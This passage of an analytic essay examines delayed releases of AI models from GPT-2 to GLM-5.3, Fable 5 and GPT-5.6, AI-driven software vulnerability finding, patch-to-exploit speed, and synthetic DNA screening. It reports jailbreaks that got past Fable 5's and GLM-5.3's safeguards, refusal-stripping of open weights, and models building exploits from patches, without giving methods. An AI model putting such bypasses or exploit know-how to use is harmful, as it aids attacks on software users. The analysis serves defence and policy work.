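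Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, did publish their replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the collections they tried. They released the weights after OpenAI's August release but before its last one, so the public had no access to a full-sized model for between six months and 264 days.

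The students also had to build their own training dataset, because OpenAI had not released its own. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023.

Most of the delay came from other groups' restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld their largest versions. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times the size of the full GPT-2. Such restraint is fragile because any one group can end the delay by publishing. If six groups each had an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would be 74%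 (1 − 0.8^6).

### What OpenAI did with the nine months

OpenAI shared the unreleased models with selected researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at the University of Texas studied whether software could still detect text from retrained versions of the model, and a group at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias.

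In May, OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four models, including the two it was still withholding. People working on detection could therefore study the largest model's writing without having the model. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that detection work needed the models themselves, because large language models were the best tool for recognising generated text. If they were right, withholding GPT-2 also slowed work on detecting its output.

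OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but most of the texts it flagged could still be human-written. If one text in 100 is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 texts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. OpenAI thought a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful in practice. At 99.9%, the same 10,000 texts would produce about 100 correct flags and 10 wrong ones.

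When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 in November, it concluded that readers find the model's text convincing, that people can retrain the model for misuse, that generated text is hard to detect, that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far, and that the field needs standards for studying bias. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it. In a survey by the Cornell team, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the model released in August. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the largest model, but it also means the final months of the delay held back very little. Other organisations had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide a complete test case of a staged release.

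In those nine months, people therefore learned about the threat but developed no working protection against it. The delay did give them time for the discussion OpenAI had asked for, and several other developers copied OpenAI's approach.

### Was the delay needless?

Critics said at the time that the danger was exaggerated, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the case for release mainly because nobody else had done so carefully, and did not claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model as a habit AI researchers would need as their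 models grew more powerful.

A desire for publicity explains at most part of what OpenAI did. The announcement did bring it publicity, but a company that wanted only attention had little reason to spend nine months on partner studies and detection research.

The lack of known serious misuse after GPT-2's delayed release is not evidence that the delay worked, because people would have seen the same thing if GPT-2 had never been much use to propagandists. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since readers found the text convincing and detectors were unreliable. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

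Events after the delay are better evidence. If withholding GPT-2 had been preventing a surge in disinformation, that surge should have followed the public release of the weights, because nobody had built a reliable defence in the meantime. No large campaign using GPT-2 came to light. The most likely explanation is that the model was too weak to be worth the trouble when people could write propaganda themselves. That makes the delay mostly unnecessary in hindsight, though OpenAI could not have been sure of this in February 2019.

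### Kimi K3's eleven days

In July 2026 Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service eleven days before it planned to release the weights. Moonshot does not seem to have presented the delay as a safety measure, but AISI and CAISI used it as one by publishing their joint test before the weights came out. TechInformed quotes their conclusion that the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it a way in.

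Defenders learned from the findings what anyone would soon be able to download, but few companies can do much with such a warning in less than eleven days. Moonshot had not made publication depend on any test, and it released the weights despite the findings.

A leak can end even a short delay early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts this, notes that staged releases have no standard length and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

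### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Customers could use the model through Z.ai's service from the first day, but the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for security partners it had vetted.

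Reports disagree about when the delay ended. Some give 28 August, the date Z.ai planned. DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (2026), for example, added two weeks to the announcement date. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Italian technology site Noze, gives 25 August, based on the model's Hugging Face page. The earlier date has better support because it comes from a record of the release, but it may be the day Z.ai created the page, which could be a few days before the public could open it. The delay therefore lasted between 11 and about 14 days.

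Two weeks is enough for some useful work. Testers can measure what the model can do, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 in less time, and the developer can correct obvious weaknesses in the model's refusals. Partners can scan their most important software and begin reporting what they find. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also describes a programme through which open-source maintainers could ask Z.ai to scan their software.

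Repairs take longer. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic had written in June that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, since checking, reporting and fixing them took more time. Even with Project Zero's deadline, companies took 52 days on average in 2021. With Commey's baseline rates, the probability that the selected defenders finish a protection within two weeks, and before attackers find a substitute, is

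[2.5/3.45] × [1 − e^(−3.45 × 14/365)] = 0.09

Even this 9% is probably too high, since it consists of lucky early finishes.

Users could also undo much of Z.ai's own work on the day of release by stripping refusals from the published weights. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the model. Its licence requires a security review only from companies with revenue above $10 billion that offer the model as a service, which does nothing to stop criminals. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, more than 441,000 times.

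OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's researchers later built with GLM-5.3 support the concern, although those were tests. The two-week delay made little difference to that threat. It would have been more useful if Z.ai had been prepared to cancel or postpone the release after a bad result, but Z.ai never said what result would make it do so.

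### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government also imposed delays in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that led it to switch off both versions for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

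The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could already get the ability that had alarmed the government from other models, and switching off Fable 5 did not delay them.

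Anthropic spent the interval training a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers considered both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about new jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

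On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter of 30 June, which says Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export either model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Nearly all of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted, and the government may have had concerns that it did not share. But according to the published record, the suspension led only to a filter for one minor weakness and some promises about later models, while the public lost access to Fable 5 and defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic could probably have built the filter without taking Fable 5 offline.

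### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave access only to a small group. Quartz (2026) reports that the group began with 20 partners, and that two White House offices had asked for the restriction because the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wide release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information.

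OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. A presidential order earlier that month had told federal agencies to set up a system that let companies give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) nevertheless objects to making such a process permanent, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

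OpenAI said it would use the preview to see whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work, while outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards. OpenAI had already done much of the testing before the preview, including using more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

The White House cleared the release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. He did not specify them there, and OpenAI did not reply before publication when Nextgov asked whether it had altered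 the models (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the changes were valuable.

Unlike the technique in the Amazon report, GPT-5.6's best hacking abilities were not yet available in any open-weight model. The restriction therefore kept them from most attackers, though only for 13 days. The public version released afterwards still had safeguards.

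### A task and an exit condition

A delay is easier to justify when someone needs the time for a specific task and has said in advance what conditions must be met before the delay ends. The five delays differ in both respects.

| Delay | Task | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Study misuse and detection | A schedule, which new evidence of misuse could change |
| Kimi K3 | None announced | A date |
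| GLM-5.3 | Test and strengthen safeguards | A date, once the safety work was complete |
| Fable 5 | None at first, later to block one technique | Government approval, with no published criteria |
| GPT-5.6 | Test safeguards with selected users | Government approval, with no published criteria |

OpenAI came closest to setting a real exit condition with GPT-2. In August 2019 it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said it could change that plan based on a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version. It didn't specify how much misuse would change the plan.

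A release date alone gives the developer no reason to stop if the tests go badly, while a condition alone can keep a model off the market indefinitely, especially if nobody outside the government knows what the condition is. A developer could combine the two by promising to publish the weights after 60 days unless, for example, testers find that the model can take over a well-defended network without help. It would also have to say what it would do in that case, such as keeping the weights private and offering the model only through its own service.

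The task also has to concern something attackers can't already do. Once Anthropic knew about the Amazon report, it had a precise task with Fable 5 and completed it quickly, but blocking the technique kept little from anyone who could use a weaker model. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Under their draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, how easily others could discover it, and how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the last measure.

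## Have software defenders used the time they were given?

After April 2026, defenders found software flaws much faster, and some large software makers fixed theirs almost as fast as they were found. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, fell behind. By November they had published fixes for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Meanwhile, AI models became able to turn a published fix into an attack within hours, so users now have less time to install fixes.

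### From discovery to installation

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that its maintainers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to do something the computer's owner never allowed, such as reading private files. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

Protecting users from a software flaw takes five steps. Someone discovers the flaw, and someone verifies that it is real and judges how serious it is. The finder then discloses it to the maintainers, usually in private. The maintainers write, test and publish a patch, and finally users install it. The slowest step limits how much protection users get. If a project can repair ten flaws a month, using a model to find 200 a month instead of 20 mostly lengthens its backlog, although the maintainers can at least choose the ten most dangerous to repair.

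Finding software flaws used to be slow, but AI has made it faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By May 2026, a month and a half into Project Glasswing, Anthropic considered the steps after discovery to be the bottleneck.

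### Project Glasswing

In the programme's first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two of the four usual severity ratings. Most partners found hundreds. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. About 150 organisations from more than 15 countries joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said at the time that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

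By October the totals were much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Only some partners answered Anthropic's survey, so the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

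These totals count discoveries, so they don't show how many flaws the partners repaired, and outsiders can't check them. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix flaws in their own products without saying who or what found them. The public can follow only Anthropic's open-source work, for which the company publishes a running tally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, give the figures for 2 November:

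| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Flaws for which maintainers published a patch | 629 |
| Patches that users installed | No count |

The rows don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sends some reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for them that way. Still, the big drops come at verification and repair.

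### Verification

Reviewers reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. By late May they had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Without this review, a maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would have treated more than a third of these reports as more urgent than they were.

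Review is also very slow. Between 26 August and 2 November, reviewers checked 1,368 candidates, or about 20 a day. At that rate, they would need more than four years to check the remaining 31,590. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the models added 11,813 candidates to the queue over about the same period, more than eight for each one reviewed.

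In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans an open-source project's code and sends the findings straight to its maintainers. According to KIberblick, Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 reports without checking them first, at the projects' request. This clears Anthropic's queue partly by moving the checking to the maintainers.

Checking reported flaws can burden maintainers, as it has at curl, a tool that much other software uses to transfer data. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five flaws that Mythos Preview had "confirmed". Only one was real, and its severity was low. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since late October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public because it can no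 longer handle so many private reports. But curl is unusually well tested, and most of the candidate flaws that outside reviewers checked in other projects were real.

### Repair

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

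Five months later, the share for flaws of all severities was 12%. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, and many of the November reports were again recent. But if the earlier explanation were right, the share should have risen as maintainers caught up, and there is no sign of that. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That was probably too optimistic as a forecast, because an average taken a few weeks into a programme can include only repairs finished quickly.

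VulnCheck puts the number of fixed flaws even lower, at 217, and calls the result "a staggering failure". It counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick compared this count with the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, which also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the bug report. The dashboard's figure is the better measure of protection. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products at the end of its article, but that doesn't make its counts wrong.

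VulnCheck also found that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. A duplicate is a flaw that someone else had already reported or fixed. That is good if the other finder was a defender, but it also means that a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue doesn't stay secret for long.

Deadlines have not solved the problem. When Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines in November, some serious flaws were still unpublished after the old 90-day limit, and the company gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. It will also bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. That may help when a report has gone unread, but not when a volunteer has read it and has no time to act on it.

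### Companies that repair their own software

Mozilla did much better with Firefox. It fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, including one that was 20 years old. The April total roughly equals that of the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, and Mozilla's monthly figures are consistent with this.

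Most of the increase came from Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the model with 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Outsiders reported another 41 of April's flaws. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 as it had with the public model Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. But some of that improvement came from Mozilla's preparation. Since February, it had been building a system that runs a model on one file after another, tests whether each suspected flaw is real, removes duplicates and passes the rest to programmers, so it only had to swap models when it got Mythos Preview.

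Mozilla is the clearest case of a defender using a head start well. It shipped the 271 fixes in April, about four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and Mozilla describes long working days. Few open-source projects could assemble a group like that. Mozilla also delivers its patches automatically, so users only have to restart the browser.

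Other companies also repaired their own code quickly. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to customers fixing their own software, whereas open-source patches usually need a volunteer and a formal disclosure. These customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, so their progress didn't depend on early access. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

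OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak, which is similar to Glasswing. In *a year to fix security*, jyn describes both as working with companies, foundations, governments and charities to find and fix flaws using frontier models.

The surge also appears in public records. Mantell and Stewart cite Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, who found that 21 major organisations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that AI caused the rise, but it doesn't show how much came from Mythos Preview and how much from public models.

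VulnCheck's count of flaws credited to Anthropic seems to contradict this, but it greatly understates what Glasswing found. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's 93,450 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. However, a partner that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to credit Anthropic, and a single entry can cover many flaws. Three of the entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 flaws between them. The count is still a useful check on claims that nobody can otherwise verify.

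### How a fix helps attackers

Most cyberattacks use flaws that the software's maker has already patched but the victim has not, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes. The *patch gap* is the time between when outsiders can first see a fix and when users have installed it. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. The maker can't prevent this, because users need the corrected code. Open-source projects often reveal the flaw even earlier, because their programmers correct the public code before they release a new version.

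Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take experts a long time. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the patch for the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

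In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could exploit N-days, which are flaws that are already public but that some users have yet to patch. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches. It triggered the underlying flaw in 14 cases and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Users had waited a median of 19 days for a fix to be released after it appeared in Mozilla's public code. Claude Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, built two exploits with its safeguards turned off.

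Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview triggered the flaw behind 18 of 21 patches and built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight attacks cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. Microsoft's system for updating company computers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may be delaying the wrong ones.

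Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences. The Windows attacks work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. But the study shows that the step that used to need the scarcest experts now takes hours and costs a few thousand dollars.

By contrast, the $1,000 attacks that GLM-5.3 built for Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI in October worked against the whole browser. Mozilla tries to hide the purpose of unshipped fixes in its public code by describing them as ordinary improvements, but the model recognised the ones that mattered, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Its attacks worked against every version that was current between 17 September and 26 October.

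*GLM-5.3*, a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, adds that the model needed 12 to 48 hours each time. The model also had to find an undisclosed flaw to escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The attacks therefore depended partly on an ordinary zero-day that Mozilla's months of scanning had missed or that newer code had introduced. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although a better model might succeed.

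### The cost of updating late

How much these faster exploits matter depends on how quickly people update. Suppose a company updates its computers evenly over T days after a patch appears, and attackers have an exploit after e days. At that point, a share (T − e)/T of the computers is still unpatched, and those computers wait another (T − e)/2 days on average. Multiplying the two gives the average exposure across all the company's computers:

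(T − e)² / 2T

If the company takes 30 days to update everything and attackers take two weeks to strike, the average exposure is about four days. If attackers take one day, it rises to 14 days. The company could cut that to less than three days by updating everything within a week. An organisation that finished its updates within 30 days would have escaped WannaCry, but the same routine now leaves it exposed for weeks.

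Fixing more flaws makes it more dangerous to update late. Mozilla released 423 fixes for Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a normal month. They made Firefox safer for everyone who installed them, but each one also gave attackers a possible clue about how to attack people who hadn't. A programme like Glasswing can therefore reduce the risk for organisations that update quickly and increase it for those that don't, until they catch up.

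Software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it to users. Mozilla moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Epoch AI's results suggest that weekly updates are not enough, since GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox released over about 40 days, close to one a week. The researchers advise makers to ship fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

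Keeping a flaw's technical details secret helps less than it used to. Anthropic normally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes a full description of the flaw, and from January 2027 it will wait 30. But the models in these two studies worked without such a description, so users who treat its publication as their deadline for installing the patch will be too late.

### Can defenders win?

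Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded from Mozilla's work that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The idea is that a program contains a limited number of flaws that anyone can find, so if its makers fix them first, attackers with the same model will have little left to use. Makers can also examine new code first, because attackers can only start after its release. Mozilla plans to have models check every change to Firefox as programmers submit it.

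Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many organisations can't install patches quickly because their security teams often have to check that a patch won't crash anything, and installing it may mean shutting a system down. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance periods or software that only the manufacturer can change.

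jyn's essay is more pessimistic. It points out that anyone with some savings can run the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, and considers it quite likely that the model could find and exploit flaws in real services with almost no human help. In that case attackers no longer have to choose a few worthwhile targets. Small organisations, which have so far relied partly on not being worth an expert's time, would lose that protection.

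Holley's claim holds up best for software with a large paid staff and automatic updates. Even there it is still only a prospect, since an open-weight model could break into Firefox six months after the big round of fixes. Chrome's resistance is better evidence that a well-defended program can make attacks expensive. The critics have the stronger case for industrial equipment, medical devices and small open-source projects, because finding bugs faster doesn't help when fixing them or installing the fixes is the slow step.

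Some measures avoid the patch gap by protecting against flaws that nobody has found yet. Mozilla saw in its records of the models' attempts to break Firefox that they repeatedly tried a type of attack that an earlier change to the browser's design had made impossible. Rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors has a similar effect. So do basic precautions such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, which can stop an intruder who has stolen a password. These measures take longer than a single patch, but they don't show attackers where to find a flaw.

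### Attacks since capable open-weight models appeared

So far there is little public evidence of the wave of attacks that many people feared. *GLM-5.3*, an article on Donweb's blog, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of reported attacks is unlikely to be due to a lack of ability, since in one test GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

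But a month is short, and attacks by an open-weight model are hard to attribute, because no developer has records of what the attacker asked it to do. There are signs that hackers are interested in using these models. A security consultant told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the earlier GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

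Some attackers already move faster than most organisations can patch. In two cases that Digital Today cites from Google's M-Trends 2026 report, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the programming tool Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. That speed doesn't prove the attackers used AI, but a company that needs a week to install a patch would have been too late whether or not they did.

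VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it could trace to Anthropic, one in the publishing software Ghost and the other in a file server. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time, and it doesn't cover the thousands that Anthropic has found but not yet published. A better test will come as Anthropic's 30-day deadlines take effect in 2027 and it publishes flaws that maintainers still haven't patched.

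## What if the defence takes longer to build than the delay lasts?

Biological weapons are the hardest case for buying time. The main defences take months or years to build, and an open-weight model may match a withheld one before then. The head start would therefore usually end before the defences were complete. The delay could still save lives, because partial defences help and the danger is lower in every month that attackers lack the model.

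### Why biology is harder than software

Mozilla sent 271 fixes to Firefox users in a single update in April 2026, but someone has to make and deliver each vaccine dose, mask and air filter, and persuade people to use it. Much of this depends on regulators, ministries and hospitals, which often plan their budgets a year or more ahead.

The damage is also harder to contain. A company can restore its files from a backup, but an infectious disease spreads from its first victims to people the attacker never targeted, so a single failure of the defence could be a catastrophe. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once against ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10).

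A hacker can carry out a model's advice on the same computer, but someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Defenders can therefore still obstruct the work of making a pathogen after the model has become freely available.

### When developers became concerned

AI companies began to treat this danger as imminent in 2025. Toner cites OpenAI's safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI, some tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

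In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against such misuse and better protection for its weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed these measures. Anthropic's policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold.

By September 2026, Anthropic had gone further. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only vetted users get the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists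 a similar arrangement, "trust-based access", among the safeguards for a specialised biology model the company presented in October.

Anthropic has also blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The scientists' intentions are unclear from this description. Anthropic could block them only because they were using its service rather than an open-weight model.

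### How far behind are open-weight models in biology?

The lags of three to ten months reported for open-weight models come from hacking tests and general benchmarks. None of these tests or benchmarks measures how well a model helps a novice with biology, so any figure for the lag in biology is an assumption.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts written by experts. But the test, described in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), measures which prompts a model refuses rather than its knowledge of biology, and a model that refuses nothing may still give useless advice.

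General ability gives a rough indication of how far behind open-weight models are. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 in early 2026, and GPT-5 came out about three months after Claude Opus 4. If help with biology improves along with general ability, open-weight models reached the level that prompted Anthropic's precautions less than nine months after Claude Opus 4 was released. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge of biology almost intact, so refusals would not have made up for this. Open-weight models could still be further behind in practical laboratory help than in general knowledge, but only a direct test would show whether they are.

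### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders checks whether the customer is legitimate and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. This screening works whichever AI model the customer has used.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and report suspicious orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that under the previous rules, suppliers mainly vouched for their own compliance.

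The policy came 15 months after the deadline in a presidential order. It takes full effect in October 2027, 26 months after that deadline, even though it requires no new factory or scientific discovery. It also leaves out privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier soon after its next term begins in January 2027, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the rules might not be ready until early 2028.

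*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes several American scientists on the limits of the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks a determined buyer could get around parts of it. Drew Endy of Stanford points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States, and calls screening one tool among many.

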